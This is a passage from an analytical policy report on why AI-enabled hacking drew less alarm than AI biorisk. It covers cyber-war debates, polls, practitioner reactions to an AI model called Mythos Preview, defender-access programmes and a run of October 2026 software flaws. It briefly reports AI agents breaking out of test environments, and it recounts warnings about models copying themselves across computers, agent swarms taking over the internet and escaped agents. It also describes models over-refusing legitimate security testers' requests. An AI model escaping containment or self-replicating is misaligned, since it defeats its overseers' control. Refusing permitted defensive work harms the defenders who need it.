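Then, in the attack that mattered most politically, Russian hackers interfered in the 2016 election without attacking any power stations. Lawson and Middleton cite a growing number of experts who think the fixation on infrastructure had left the country watching for the wrong kind of attack. Lewis, for example, said American defenders had built a "cyber Maginot Line" that their opponents went around. A few months before the Russian operation, James Clapper, the director of national intelligence, had told Congress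 that "cyber Armageddon" was not the real threat.

People went on using the label for events that did not fit it. Valeriano objects to applying it to the theft of records from the federal personnel office and to the SolarWinds breach, because neither caused anything like the death and destruction it implies. He argues that a catastrophe of that kind would be impossible to miss.

Officials had been imagining hacking as a catastrophe for a generation, which rules out one simple version of the familiarity explanation, that hacking seemed too mundane for them to see it that way. Officials were also the people most inclined to keep repeating the warning, though Clapper was an important exception. Mainly scholars and security specialists stopped believing it. After 2016, officials also had a better reason than boredom to avoid talk of catastrophe, since critics were arguing that it had helped to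 hide a real attack.

### Was cyber war overstated?

Academic critics went beyond objecting to a metaphor and doubted that cyberwar was likely. RUSI's *AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the London defence think tank, traces the debate to 1993, when the RAND analysts John Arquilla and David Ronfeldt announced that "cyberwar is coming". Nearly twenty years later, the political scientist Thomas Rid replied that cyber war had never happened, was not happening, and was unlikely to happen in future. Erik Gartzke, another political scientist, added that a country would start one only if it believed it could withstand conventional American military power, because an attacker able to black out a city would also have to be ready for the war that followed.

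Gartzke's point helps explain why states held back, but it does not apply to every potential attacker. Criminals may not expect a military response, and an AI agent that has escaped control may not respond to threats at all. Someone could accept his argument in full and still worry about those cases.

Going years without a digital catastrophe is weak evidence against the possibility of a rare one, but it does count against predictions that one was imminent. If the risk had been 10% a year, the chance of avoiding a catastrophe for 25 years would have been about 7%. At 1% a year, it would have been about 78%.

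Johansmeyer went further, arguing that fear of AI hacking was following the same path as fear of cyber war, with more alarm than the evidence supported, and that exaggeration was a bigger problem than AI. He thought one sign of this was how often writers on the subject relied on words such as "could" and "may". He again quoted Lewis, who said that, as analysis, cyber catastrophe was "entirely imaginary".

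Johansmeyer used the failure of one set of warnings to discredit another, which is a clear example of lost credibility. But he was complaining that alarm about AI hacking had grown too big too fast, which suggests that earlier false alarms had not made people stop listening. His point about conditional language also applies to biology, since the 2023 warnings about AI and pandemics were full of "could" and "may", and heads of government still acted on them.

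His view is still common among people who study conflict. In a 2026 Texas National Security Review podcast interview, *The Balance of Control and Vulnerability Cyber and Nuclear Risks*, a researcher called analogies with Pearl Harbor, Armageddon and 9/11 "kind of irresponsible" because they draw attention to worst cases or unlikely events.

### Experiments on how people react

Habituation is easier to test than lost credibility, at least in part. If people have grown used to hacking, they should react less strongly to a cyberattack than to another kind of attack that does the same damage.

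Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider tested whether the method of an attack affects what retaliation people support, in an experiment they described on the political science site Good Authority. They recruited almost 1,100 Americans through an online labour market. Each person read about one attack on critical infrastructure and then said what kind of retaliation they would support. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) sets out the nine scenarios, all involving an American power plant. The attack was cyber, conventional or nuclear, and it caused economic damage, loss of life or nuclear fallout. The researchers could then compare different methods of attack that had the same result.

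Kreps and Schneider found that people were less willing to retaliate for a cyberattack than for a conventional or nuclear attack, even when each killed thousands of Americans. In that case, 42% of respondents supported retaliatory airstrikes if the attackers had used computers, compared with 55% for conventional weapons and 62% for nuclear weapons. If the researchers divided people evenly, only about 120 read each scenario, so the 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks has a margin of error of about 12 points. The direction of the effect is more certain than its size, because the researchers found the same reluctance when they compared the methods more generally.

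They suggested several reasons. Americans had never seen a cyberattack kill thousands of people, and might be unable to imagine how they would feel. A hacker is harder to identify than the source of an airstrike. Deaths from a failed water supply would come days later, and there would be no bombs or bullets to cause visceral fear. None of these reasons quite describes habituation. The first comes closest, if years of mild attacks had taught people that hacking is mild, but even then the problem would be that they had never experienced a deadly attack.

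Shandler and colleagues reached a different result when they showed 1,848 people in the United States, Britain and Israel professionally made television news reports of a terrorist attack on a railway. They randomly varied whether the attack was physical or digital and whether anyone died. People who saw a cyberattack were less willing to support military strikes than those who saw a physical attack if nobody died, but equally willing if someone did. Anger, rather than fear, explained how the reports affected support for strikes.

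Two differences between the experiments could explain their conflicting results. Shandler and colleagues showed people a news broadcast, which makes a death more vivid than a written description does, and told them that terrorists were responsible. Their result suggests that any numbness to hacking disappears once people can see that it has killed someone. Political Violence at a Glance's *The Insidious Political Consequences of Cyberattacks* describes similar reactions, including "overwhelming" demands for retaliation after vivid news of attacks on railways, although some of the research it covers may overlap with the same team's.

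Other researchers have found reasons for restraint that have little to do with familiarity:

- **Doubt about the attacker.** In *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, a study of 2,025 Americans, people supported retaliation less when they were less certain who was responsible. The effect depended on which country they suspected and on their own party.
- **Proportion.** Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans favour retaliation in kind. Someone who opposes airstrikes after a cyberattack may simply want to hack back.
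- **The type of weapon.** Sukin, at Oxford, asked Americans which military strikes they would accept, varying the weapon, the expected civilian deaths and the chance of success. People accepted cyberattacks most readily, ahead of conventional strikes, and were much less willing to accept chemical and biological weapons, even when the other features were the same.

Sukin's result may be the most relevant to AI policy. It suggests that people find biological weapons more horrifying than hacking, regardless of the death toll. That could have made a biological warning more persuasive in 2023 even if nobody had ever suffered a data breach.

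None of these experiments tests habituation directly, because they all compare reactions to different attacks at one time. A direct test would compare people who had lived through many breaches with similar people who had not. The experiments also measure views on retaliation, whereas an official deciding how to regulate AI has to judge how likely a disaster is. *Responding to Uncertainty*, which reviews this research, acknowledges that it is "not particularly clear" why people favour restraint after cyberattacks.

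### The public was worried

The evidence is clearer for the public, whose concern stayed high in polls. Gallup began asking Americans about cyberterrorism in February 2016, when 73% called it a critical threat to the country's vital interests over the next ten years (Gallup, 2016). During the same period, amid the Zika outbreak, 63% said this of the spread of infectious diseases. By February 2023, the share for cyberterrorism was 84%, ten points above Iran's nuclear programme (Gallup, 2023). Gallup's *Cyberterrorism, Iran's Nuclear Gains Concern Americans Most* reports another round of the survey, in which cyberterrorism ranked first among 13 threats at 79%.

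A Pew survey had similar results. According to The Hill's *Americans now fear cyberattack more than nuclear attack*, 71% of Americans rated cyberattacks from other countries as a major threat, a larger share than for infectious disease. The public therefore ranked the two threats in the opposite order to the one that came to dominate AI policy. Worry had also risen during years when hacking became more common, whereas habituation should have made it fall.

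People were also worried about cyberattacks that use AI. In Verasight's *Americans are concerned about AI-enabled cyberattacks* (2025), 85% of 1,509 American adults were concerned about them, 58% were very or extremely concerned, and only 9% were not concerned at all. Verasight published this result without comparable figures for other dangers from AI, so it does not show whether people worried more about hacking than about those dangers.

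Polls from 2026 suggest that many people think of the danger in personal terms. In February, 71% of Americans expected AI to make their personal information less secure, according to the Pew Research Center's *Americans largely think AI will make their personal information less secure* (2026). Two months later, *Voters see AI as a risk to privacy and paychecks* (Balara, 2026) reported a Fox News poll in which 63% of voters thought AI hurt privacy and 56% thought it hurt job creation. Neither question was specifically about cyberattacks, and privacy also covers what companies do with data.

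People can tell a pollster that a threat is critical without doing anything about it. *Responding to Uncertainty* cites research showing that individual concern about cybersecurity is low and hard to change, so people may fear hacking as a national danger while doing little about their own passwords. Getting used to hacking could still have affected what people did or how much disruption they tolerated. But it can't have made them indifferent, and the public would have been receptive to officials who wanted to treat AI hacking as a grave danger.

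### Habituation in Washington

Officials may have become more used to hacking than voters did. A policy report carried by The Republic of Agora (2025) compares Washington to a frog in slowly heating water. By its account, the government at first took Russian hacking for normal espionage or low-level harassment. Chinese theft of trade secrets was annoying at first, then expensive, and finally a threat to the survival of many businesses, but the change never seemed sudden enough to force a response. Foreign policy specialists left the subject to technology experts and thought of cyberattacks more as crimes than as weapons. American reluctance to retaliate became the default policy without anyone quite deciding that it should.

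War games offer some support. Kreps and Schneider cite evidence that American decision-makers in simulated crises were more likely to ignore a cyberattack of any severity than to answer it with military force. The players may have ignored attacks because they were used to hacking, or because doing so was a sensible way to avoid a war. They might also have reacted differently to thousands of real deaths.

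The legal record is just as ambiguous. President Biden's 2023 proposal for cloud companies relied on a national emergency over foreign hacking that was already eight years old, so the emergency had plainly become routine. Yet officials had kept it in force and were using it to justify new controls. Britain's cyber agency said in 2024 that AI would make phishing and ransomware worse. That looks like habituation, but it was also a fair description of what attackers were doing with AI at the time.

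### Professionals after Mythos

Security professionals' response to Anthropic's Mythos Preview is the clearest sign that experience reduces alarm. Within weeks of the model's unveiling, officials in several countries were meeting banks to discuss the danger. Security professionals were calmer, according to *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal. Isaac Evans, who runs the software security firm Semgrep, described "a really big communication gap between practitioners and policymakers". He accepted that the model was a real technical advance, but thought the response went beyond what anyone knew about how it would perform in practice.

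A vulnerability researcher with early access told Reuters that AI had been finding more bugs than people could deal with "for months if not years". The hard part was checking them, deciding which mattered and fixing them without breaking anything. Cynthia Kaiser, a former senior FBI cyber official, said criminals were already completing ransomware attacks in under an hour, mostly without AI.

By September the argument had moved from misuse to loss of control, after AI agents from several companies had broken out of test environments. Johnson (2026) collected objections from security specialists in *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable*, written for the trade outlet CyberScoop. Juan Andres Guerrero-Saade of the security firm SentinelOne took the break-outs seriously, but complained that people were using cybersecurity as an excuse for "AI doomer arguments". He thought they were jumping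 from the claim that AI could hack everything to the claim that it would kill everyone.

Other specialists had more specific objections. A former Anthropic employee had warned that nobody could unplug a frontier model because it would copy itself to thousands of computers. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, replied that the most capable models need what are effectively supercomputers, which exist almost only in data centres. This is a strong objection to the idea that a frontier model could run on home computers, but a weaker one to the danger from smaller models. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of agents might be able to take over the internet within six to twelve months. Ciaran Martin, the former head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, called this "not a credible warning" because Amodei had not explained how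 the swarm would exploit its targets, persist on the network or escape the police.

Tait and Martin asked for a mechanism, which people who had just grown bored with hacking probably wouldn't have done. The sceptics were also concerned about AI in general. Matt Hartman, a former senior official at the American cyber agency CISA, wanted companies to monitor their agents and limit what they are allowed to do, even if that meant losing some speed and capability.

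Robert Lee, who runs the industrial security firm Dragos, is sceptical about catastrophe but still worried. In Tom Wilson's *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Financial Times, 21 November 2026), he says the threat is less bad than people want to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He thinks defenders could win but expects that they won't. He and many colleagues believe that AI leaders' talk of worst cases distracts from the crime and warfare that AI is already assisting. Security firms sell protection against those threats, which is one reason to treat their priorities with care.

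### What experience can miss

Practitioners mostly reason from attacks they have seen. Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, told Wilson that it had tracked about 1,500 cases of cyber extortion in 2020, 7,100 in 2025 and 7,500 in the first nine months of 2026. It said none of the 2026 cases was an automated attack run by AI. This is good evidence of what extortion gangs are doing, but little evidence of what a more capable attacker could do with the same tools.

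Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped the WannaCry worm, explained why the attacks experts see may not reflect what attackers can do. Most criminals do not bother with zero-days, because phishing gets them in for free. But he suspects that leading states are stockpiling their best exploits, so that "we don't really see what they have, only what they use". An expert who has watched thousands of attacks has therefore seen very few that used the most dangerous tools.

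The conditions that kept past attacks mild could also change. In *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, Healey and Jervis (2020) argue that cyber operations have mostly acted as a pressure valve since the Cold War, because they give leaders nonlethal options. They attribute this to relatively peaceful relations between states, and think the risks could shift quickly if those relations worsened. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* adds that nobody has seen cyber operations used in a military crisis between two equally matched nuclear powers.

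AI can also change faster than practitioners' experience of it, as it did in the nine months between the Washington meeting of July 2025 and Mythos Preview. Reuters, in the report carried by Insurance Journal, said the model's heavy computing needs limited who could use it, but thought this was unlikely to last. Nick Adam of the financial company State Street told a panel at Vanderbilt University that the difficulty of running such a model well would be "solved pretty quickly". Practitioners' calm is therefore better evidence about the next few months than about the next few years. None of this proves that a catastrophe is coming, and practitioners are right to ask how one would happen.

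### Cause or company?

Familiarity was certainly present while officials treated AI hacking as less than catastrophic. It is much harder to show that it was the cause.

The lost-credibility explanation does not easily fit biology. Predictions of an engineered pandemic had not come true either, yet governments listened when AI companies and scientists repeated them. The difference may be that hacking happens every day. People who hear a warning about a digital catastrophe can compare it with hundreds of attacks that cost money and killed few or none, while a warning about a pathogen reminds them of natural pandemics. On this view, habituation and lost credibility work together. Ordinary breaches provide constant evidence against the extreme version of the warning, though they do not make people indifferent.

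The split after Mythos fits this account. Practitioners, who dealt with attacks every day, were less alarmed by the model than policymakers were. However, practitioners also understood the technology better, knew how long fixes take and had products to sell, so experience of hacking is only one possible reason for the difference. Governments reacted quickly in April 2026, which shows that they could still be alarmed after thirty years of breaches and false alarms.

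Familiarity with hacking and with warnings about it probably changed how specialists discussed AI hacking and made them slower to call it a catastrophe. The evidence for this is reasonable for security professionals and thin for serving officials, while the evidence about the public mostly contradicts it. Those who have openly cited past false alarms to dismiss warnings about AI are mainly scholars and commentators. Showing that familiarity decided policy would require finding the same reasoning in the advice that ministers and company safety teams received in 2023.

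## Did AI's value to defenders weaken the case for limits?

Someone who takes AI hacking seriously can still oppose limits on the models capable of it. People who maintain software need to find its flaws before attackers do, so a rule that keeps a model from criminals may also keep it from the engineers trying to stop them. Companies publicly gave this reason when they loosened restrictions in 2026. It is harder to establish whether this concern had also held back limits before then.

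### From finding a flaw to installing a fix

Attackers and defenders start with the same work. Both have to find a mistake in the code and work out what it would let an intruder do. Both may also write an exploit, because developers often want a working demonstration before they accept that a flaw is real, and can use it later to test the fix. An attacker then only has to find machines running the software. Defenders still have several steps to complete:

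1. Someone confirms that the flaw is real and judges how serious it is.
2. They report it privately to the software's maintainers, the people responsible for the code.
3. The maintainers write a fix (a patch), check that it breaks nothing else, and release it.
4. Everyone who runs the software installs the patch.

Until the maintainers release a patch, attackers have to discover the flaw themselves. Once the patch is out, they can compare the old code with the new to see what changed, so they race to build an exploit before users install the fix. This used to take an experienced professional weeks or months, according to Reuters' *AI-discovered bugs may soon trigger fresh disruptions, cyber experts say*, and AI models can now do it in hours.

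The software industry's disclosure customs date from the slower period. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* (2026) follows the usual 90-day deadline, after which the finder makes the flaw public even if nobody has fixed it. If attackers are already using a critical flaw, the maintainers get about a week. Once a patch is out, Anthropic generally waits 45 days before publishing full technical details, so that users have time to install the patch. This delay protects users much less if an attacker with a capable model can work out the details from the patch in an afternoon.

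### Who gains when both sides improve?

The offence–defence balance is the relative advantage of attacking over defending, which researchers often measure by comparing the resources each side needs to succeed. It depends on who is attacking whom. A bank may have the advantage over a lone criminal but not over an intelligence service.

In *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019), Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe studied how the balance between attackers and defenders changes as both invest more. Their simple model of attacks on software flaws suggests that extra investment favours attackers at first and defenders later.

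Suppose, for example, that a program has 100 flaws, and that attackers and defenders search it independently and each find the same share of them. Attackers can use any flaw they have found that defenders have not fixed.

| Share of flaws each side finds | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix all they find | Flaws attackers can use if defenders fix half of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 9.5 |
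| 50% | 25 | 37.5 |
| 90% | 9 | 49.5 |
| 100% | 0 | 50 |

If defenders fix every flaw they find, attackers benefit most when each side finds half the flaws, and further progress in searching helps defenders. But if defenders fix only half of what they find, better searching by both sides keeps helping attackers. Long-run optimism about AI and security therefore depends on how fast people can install fixes, and a model that finds flaws does little to change that.

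The example leaves out that an intruder may need only one flaw, so cutting the number of usable flaws from 25 to 9 might not help much. It also leaves out the new flaws that programmers keep adding with new code. But defenders who get a better model first do much better than the table suggests. When they find 90% of the flaws and attackers find 10%, attackers can use one flaw if defenders fix everything they find, and five or six if defenders fix half.

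In *Tipping the Scales*, a report for the Washington think tank Center for a New American Security (CNAS), Withers (2025) argues that whether AI favors attackers or defenders is "not predetermined" and that research and deployment decisions can shape it. He thinks AI had helped defenders on balance up to 2025 by letting them watch more systems and respond faster, but he gives three reasons why this could change.

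AI could favor attackers over defenders in three ways. First, the most capable models are expensive to run because they need a lot of computing power, and a defender has to check every system it owns, while an attacker can spend the same money on one promising target. Second, models that could run a whole attack would make sophisticated attacks faster. These now take months of planning and thousands of hours of work, which partly explains why hacking played a modest role in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. Third, an attacker may not care if its AI tool crashes someone else's network, but a defender whose tool crashes its own company's network has a serious problem.

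The worry about cost proved at least partly right. In 2026 the White House reportedly stalled the release of Mythos to more firms, and officials gave a shortage of computing power as an important reason, according to *The Next Mythos Moments* (Leicht and Phillips-Robins, 2026), an article on the legal and security site Lawfare. But in open-source software, where anyone can read and reuse the code, the shortage of people to check and fix flaws turned out to be at least as serious.

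### How defenders' needs entered policy

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, says that developers setting cyber thresholds must weigh the benefits their models offer defenders. It adds that an ability that is advanced today may later become a routine defensive tool, so a fixed threshold can go out of date. This reasoning is sound, but it also serves the interests of companies that sell the models.

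When AI models refuse hacking questions outright, they also hinder defenders. Many organisations hire professionals to break into their systems and report how they did it, and these testers' questions can look just like a criminal's. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reported that many defenders faced high refusal rates across frontier models. OpenAI conceded in *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) that its safeguards could block legitimate work.

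OpenAI measured the problem with its own set of advanced requests, such as developing a chain of exploits or bypassing a login. GPT-5.6 Sol, its mainstream model, completed 1.5% of them. Removing the external filters for approved defenders raised this only to 2.0%, because the model itself still refused. GPT-5.6-Cyber, a version trained for security work, completed 95.0%. One sample request was for a tool to bypass the password protection on a Mac and decrypt the browser's cookies. OpenAI checks who is asking because both security testers and thieves could use such a tool.

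Governments had meanwhile paid for defensive AI directly. The best-known project was the AI Cyber Challenge, a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, with a final in August 2025. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2025) describes how teams built systems that searched C or Java code for flaws and wrote patches without help. Team Atlanta won, and the second-placed system, Buttercup, is now free for anyone to use. Buttercup relies on fuzzing, which feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash, and uses AI to guide the choice of inputs.

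The contest suited AI because crashes are easy to detect. In the same article, Hackaday covered a less successful experiment at the security firm ULTRARED, where several language models worked together to attack deliberately weak machines. They found five flaws, while the firm's conventional scanner found nearly 100. The models also reported flaws that did not exist and failed to detect some of their own successes. ULTRARED sells the scanner, so it had a reason to publicise the comparison, but the experiment still suggests AI defence in 2025 worked best on narrow tasks with a clear signal of success.

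China has run dozens of similar programmes, apparently inspired by a 2016 DARPA contest. Withers reports that China wants to use the results for both attack and defence. A government that funds a tool for finding flaws can't easily ensure that only defenders benefit, especially if it publishes the code.

This shows that defensive value was a consideration before April 2026, but there is much less evidence that it decided anything. Anthropic and xAI had set no cyber threshold, but neither is known to have given defenders' needs as its reason. The policies companies adopted once they had a model they considered dangerous give the explanation more support.

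### Giving defenders the model first

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public and, through Project Glasswing, gave it to about 50 organisations that build or maintain important software. The restricted release was itself meant to help defenders, by letting them find and fix flaws before attackers got a comparable model.

By 22 May the partners had found more than 10,000 flaws that they or the model rated high or critical in severity, according to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). Cloudflare, which carries and protects traffic for many websites, found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them rated high or critical. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of its Firefox browser. Earlier in the year, Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 in Firefox in two weeks (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security*, 2026).

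Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself, and the results show the gap between finding and fixing vulnerabilities most clearly. The early figures come from Anthropic's May update and the Cloud Security Alliance's *Project Glasswing* (2026), and the later ones from Anthropic's public dashboard (2026).

| Flaws in open-source software | May–June 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
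| Possible flaws the models found | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

The share of reported flaws with a patch doubled from 6% to 12%, but the number without one almost tripled. A flaw also counts as patched once the maintainers release a patch, whether or not anyone has installed it.

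People are the main bottleneck. Outside security firms check some of the findings before Anthropic reports them. By November these firms had reviewed 6,376 and confirmed 6,009, but Anthropic had reported only 1,862 of those to maintainers. It sent maintainers another 3,225 findings without the firms' check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Many maintainers are volunteers who already receive many worthless AI-written bug reports, and Anthropic said some had asked it to slow down. Companies repairing their own code moved faster. In three weeks, customers of a related Anthropic product used a weaker model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

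Garrity, a researcher at the security firm VulnCheck, examined Glasswing's public ledger after almost five months and found 202 fixed flaws, while the dashboard listed 421 (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026). Among the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers had rated, Claude rated 91.5% high or critical, compared with 51.3% for the maintainers. Someone else had patched at least 18 flaws before Anthropic reported them. Garrity still thought AI was very useful for finding flaws. VulnCheck sells competing information about flaws, but the difference in ratings is a good reason to discount the headline total of 10,000.

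In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, Schneier objected that Anthropic was asking people to trust it while withholding the details. Some of this secrecy is unavoidable, since publishing an unpatched flaw would help attackers. Anthropic does publish digital fingerprints of many findings before it releases the full reports, so that others can later check whether a report was changed. But the fingerprints don't show whether the thousands of unpublished findings are real.

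OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May. The Daybreak Blue level gives approved defenders OpenAI's general models with fewer filters, and the Daybreak Red level adds models trained for security work, including exploit development. Applicants must prove their identity and accept monitoring and limits on use. By September, thousands of people in about 2,000 approved organisations and workspaces had access, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders*. Daybreak therefore reached many more organisations than Glasswing, though with different models.

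OpenAI also tried to reduce maintainers' workload through its Patch the Planet project. Security researchers check the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help write the patches. In the first week, engineers from the security firm Trail of Bits worked with 19 open-source projects and raised 51 issues, 19 of which the projects had already fixed, as Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source projects fend off bugs* reported. The share fixed is much higher than Glasswing's, but the sample is tiny and the projects were probably keen to take part.

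Both programmes can be criticised for favouring large American firms. The Cloud Security Alliance counted twelve major technology partners at Glasswing's launch, and power, water and healthcare were poorly represented at first. In *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), Anthropic announced about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, covering those industries, and said hundreds of thousands of organisations would eventually need such tools. In September OpenAI promised $1 billion for water utilities, community banks, local governments and others with small budgets. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts $1bn behind cyber defence for water utilities and community banks* points out that this was credits, access and training, not cash, and Crowdfund Insider's *OpenAI Commits $1B to Frontline Cyber Defense After Models Surface Zero-Day Flaws* (2026) reports that it would start with American operators.

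The case for starting with the big suppliers is reasonable, because a fix to widely used software can protect everyone who installs it. The case is weaker for organisations that run unusual or home-made systems, which no supplier checks for them. Starting with suppliers also means a private company decides which countries' hospitals and power stations get protection first.

AI's value to defenders did not stop the US government from imposing limits. Leicht and Phillips-Robins recount that in June officials banned worldwide access to Mythos and blocked the public release of OpenAI's latest model, then lifted both restrictions at the end of the month. Security teams' need for the models may have helped keep the restrictions short, but commercial pressure is an equally plausible reason.

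### Why a head start helps less in biology

A model's knowledge of viruses could help someone design a vaccine as well as a weapon, yet companies set thresholds for biological weapons early on. So a benefit to defenders can't by itself explain why hacking was treated differently. The more important difference may be how quickly defenders can turn the benefit into protection.

Leicht and Phillips-Robins, both at the Carnegie Endowment, call the AI model Mythos "in some ways, easy to deal with". Firms such as Mozilla and Palo Alto Networks controlled the code that needed fixing and could ship a patch to their users. They might have needed only a few weeks with the model. Developing a vaccine, stockpiling protective equipment and building systems to detect new pathogens take far longer, so a government that waited until a model could help make a biological weapon would start much too late.

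On this argument, temporarily restricting a hacking model is useful by itself, because defenders use the time to fix the flaws. Restricting a biology model for the same few weeks would mostly delay the danger. Developers would need to keep the safeguards in place for much longer, and governments would have to prepare before the model existed. This is a good reason to regulate biology models earlier and more strictly, even for someone who thinks the two dangers are equally large.

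Officials probably did not reason this way in 2023, when nobody had yet tried giving defenders a dangerous model first. Leicht and Phillips-Robins used Glasswing as their example and wrote in July 2026, when it was still easy to believe that defenders could patch in time.

### "Black October"

In October 2026, AI-assisted researchers exposed several serious software flaws within days of each other. The worst were in PHP, a programming language used by roughly 70% of websites.

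The PHP Foundation had known about an underlying weakness since 2024 but could not find a way to exploit or fix it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI says ChatGPT Sol helped uncover critical PHP flaws* (2026). On 30 July the security firm Calif began examining the code with OpenAI's models, at the Foundation's request. By 11 August it had a working attack that could take over a web server without a password. Another firm, Wiz, found the flaws independently with AI. Maintainers, security firms and governments worked for two months on the fix, which required major changes to PHP's engine.

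They kept the flaw secret until shortly before the patch. On 20 October the maintainers gave website operators about 18 hours' notice of the patch so that they could prepare. Then someone accidentally released a video demonstrating the flaw, and other people used AI to work out the attack from it. Hindustan Times' *Is the internet still safe?* reports that a security company also published its own version of the fix six hours early. Governments advised operators to take vulnerable systems offline until the patch arrived, and several European government websites went offline.

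Browser makers also had to revoke weak encryption keys that week, one of which was just the number 4. GitLab, a tool that programmers use to store and share code, patched a flaw that affected 12 years of releases and had the highest possible severity score. The Center for AI Safety's *AI-Driven Cybersecurity Issues Heighten Fears of “Hackpocalypse”* reports that Microsoft issued its largest update ever, covering more than 1,400 flaws. Each fix may have been manageable alone, but the same staff often had to test and install all of them.

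It is less clear how much damage followed. Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, said that attempted attacks on the PHP flaws rose into the millions and that he had heard of some that succeeded. But attempts take little effort, so their number is a poor guide to how many servers were compromised. The security firm Hunt.io told Reuters on 22 October that the criminals it tracked did not yet seem to have a working tool. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the curl project, argued that AI tends to find exotic bugs that attackers struggle to use.

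Tom's Hardware suggests that the PHP flaws might have stayed harmless if nobody had used AI to exploit them. Defenders spent two weeks turning an old suspicion into a working exploit, and then the details leaked. But Wiz found the same flaws separately. If two groups of defenders could find them within a few months, an attacker with a similar model probably could too, and would have told nobody. Defenders were most likely right to search first, though the leak shows that searching also creates risks.

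Help Net Security's *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (2026) describes OpenAI's five-stage plan for future disclosures, which draws on lessons from the episode. Maintainers and researchers first confirm the flaw and test a fix. They then give selected distributors and hosting companies a head start, bring in governments, and tell more organisations as the release approaches. After the patch ships, they keep helping operators install it. Maintainers make the final decision on who hears early, based on whom an organisation protects, how long it needs and whether it can keep a secret. Each extra organisation told in advance is better prepared but could also leak the information.

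### Systems that nobody can patch

Even a perfectly timed release would have left some PHP users exposed, because the official patch did not cover version 8.1 or earlier. Sundararajan explains in *Black October* that volunteers such as the Czech programmer Ondřej Surý wrote updates for some older versions. OpenAI has asked maintainers and operators how to handle unsupported software in future, but has no settled answer.

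When operators cannot patch a machine, they can put a firewall in front of it to block malicious traffic, or cut the machine off from the rest of the network. These measures can work well, but somebody has to know that the machine exists and what normal traffic to it looks like. Many essential services lack people for this. Axios' *OpenAI launches plan to protect critical infrastructure from AI cyberattacks* (2026) describes operators of critical infrastructure as having long been short of money, staff and time for security.

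Attackers face no similar shortage. The Center for AI Safety reports that after an attack on refrigeration systems in French supermarkets, researchers at the security firm Claroty used AI to build working exploits for the same equipment in 28 minutes, for about $6. Nobody has confirmed that the real attackers used AI. But attacks on equipment like this may become almost free years before the owners replace it.

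Hurried patching can also cause the kind of disruption it is meant to prevent. Mother Jones reported that an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency failed in November while staff were installing patches for a flaw announced the month before. Senator Mark Warner warned that companies and agencies now had to patch huge numbers of systems, "often all at once", and that many of those systems could not withstand this.

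Prince expects the clean-up to leave the internet safer, after a couple of years in which "every single week it's going to feel like the sky is falling". But Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, no longer believes that people can fix every bug, and Jason Clinton, a senior security official at Anthropic, doubts there is time to patch critical infrastructure, according to UNN's *Cybersecurity experts sound the alarm over a new era of AI-powered hacking* (2026). Their companies sell tools for this work, but both men admitted that their programmes would fall short.

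Defenders who are slow to install fixes need attackers to go longer without a comparable model. Where systems are old, AI's value to defenders is therefore a reason to restrict public release for longer while giving defenders access. One company's restrictions cannot give them enough time, however. In June, Anthropic expected many other developers to have models like Mythos within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards. A utility that needs several years to replace its equipment would still be exposed when those models arrived.

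## Did existing cyber agencies and industry absorb the issue?

Governments already had offices responsible for protecting hospitals and utilities before AI companies began deciding which of those organisations should get a powerful hacking model first. That may have kept alarm down, because an office's staff can treat a new danger as part of their usual work if it resembles something they already handle. Nobody then has to decide whether the technology behind it needs its own rules.

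If a criminal uses an AI model to find a flaw in a hospital's software and breaks in, the hospital reports the attack, the national cyber agency warns other hospitals, and the software's maker releases a fix. They would do the same if a person had found the flaw, and they may never learn that a model was involved. They can therefore do their jobs without anyone asking whether the model should have been on sale. By contrast, a person who asks a chatbot how to grow a virus gives a health agency nothing to respond to until somebody falls ill. An official who worries about that request has to think about the model itself, or about the materials the person would need next.

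### Who was already responsible for hacking

By 2023 the work was already divided among many bodies and laws.

| Body or law | Main job | How AI hacking fits into it |
|---|---|---|
| **Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA)**, US, 2018 | Helps protect civilian government networks and critical infrastructure, mostly through advice and warnings | More advice and warnings |
| **Office of the National Cyber Director**, US, 2021 | Coordinates cyber policy from the White House | A theme in the national strategy |
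| **National Security Agency**, US, 1952 | Gathers foreign intelligence and protects military and intelligence systems | A tool for spying, and a threat to those systems |
| **Cyber Command**, US, 2010 | Runs military operations in computer networks | A weapon, for either side |
| **National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC)**, UK, 2016 | Advises organisations and helps them through serious attacks | Forecasts and guidance |
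| **NIS2 Directive**, EU, in force from January 2023 | Makes organisations in fields such as energy, transport and health manage cyber risks and report serious incidents | One more risk to manage |
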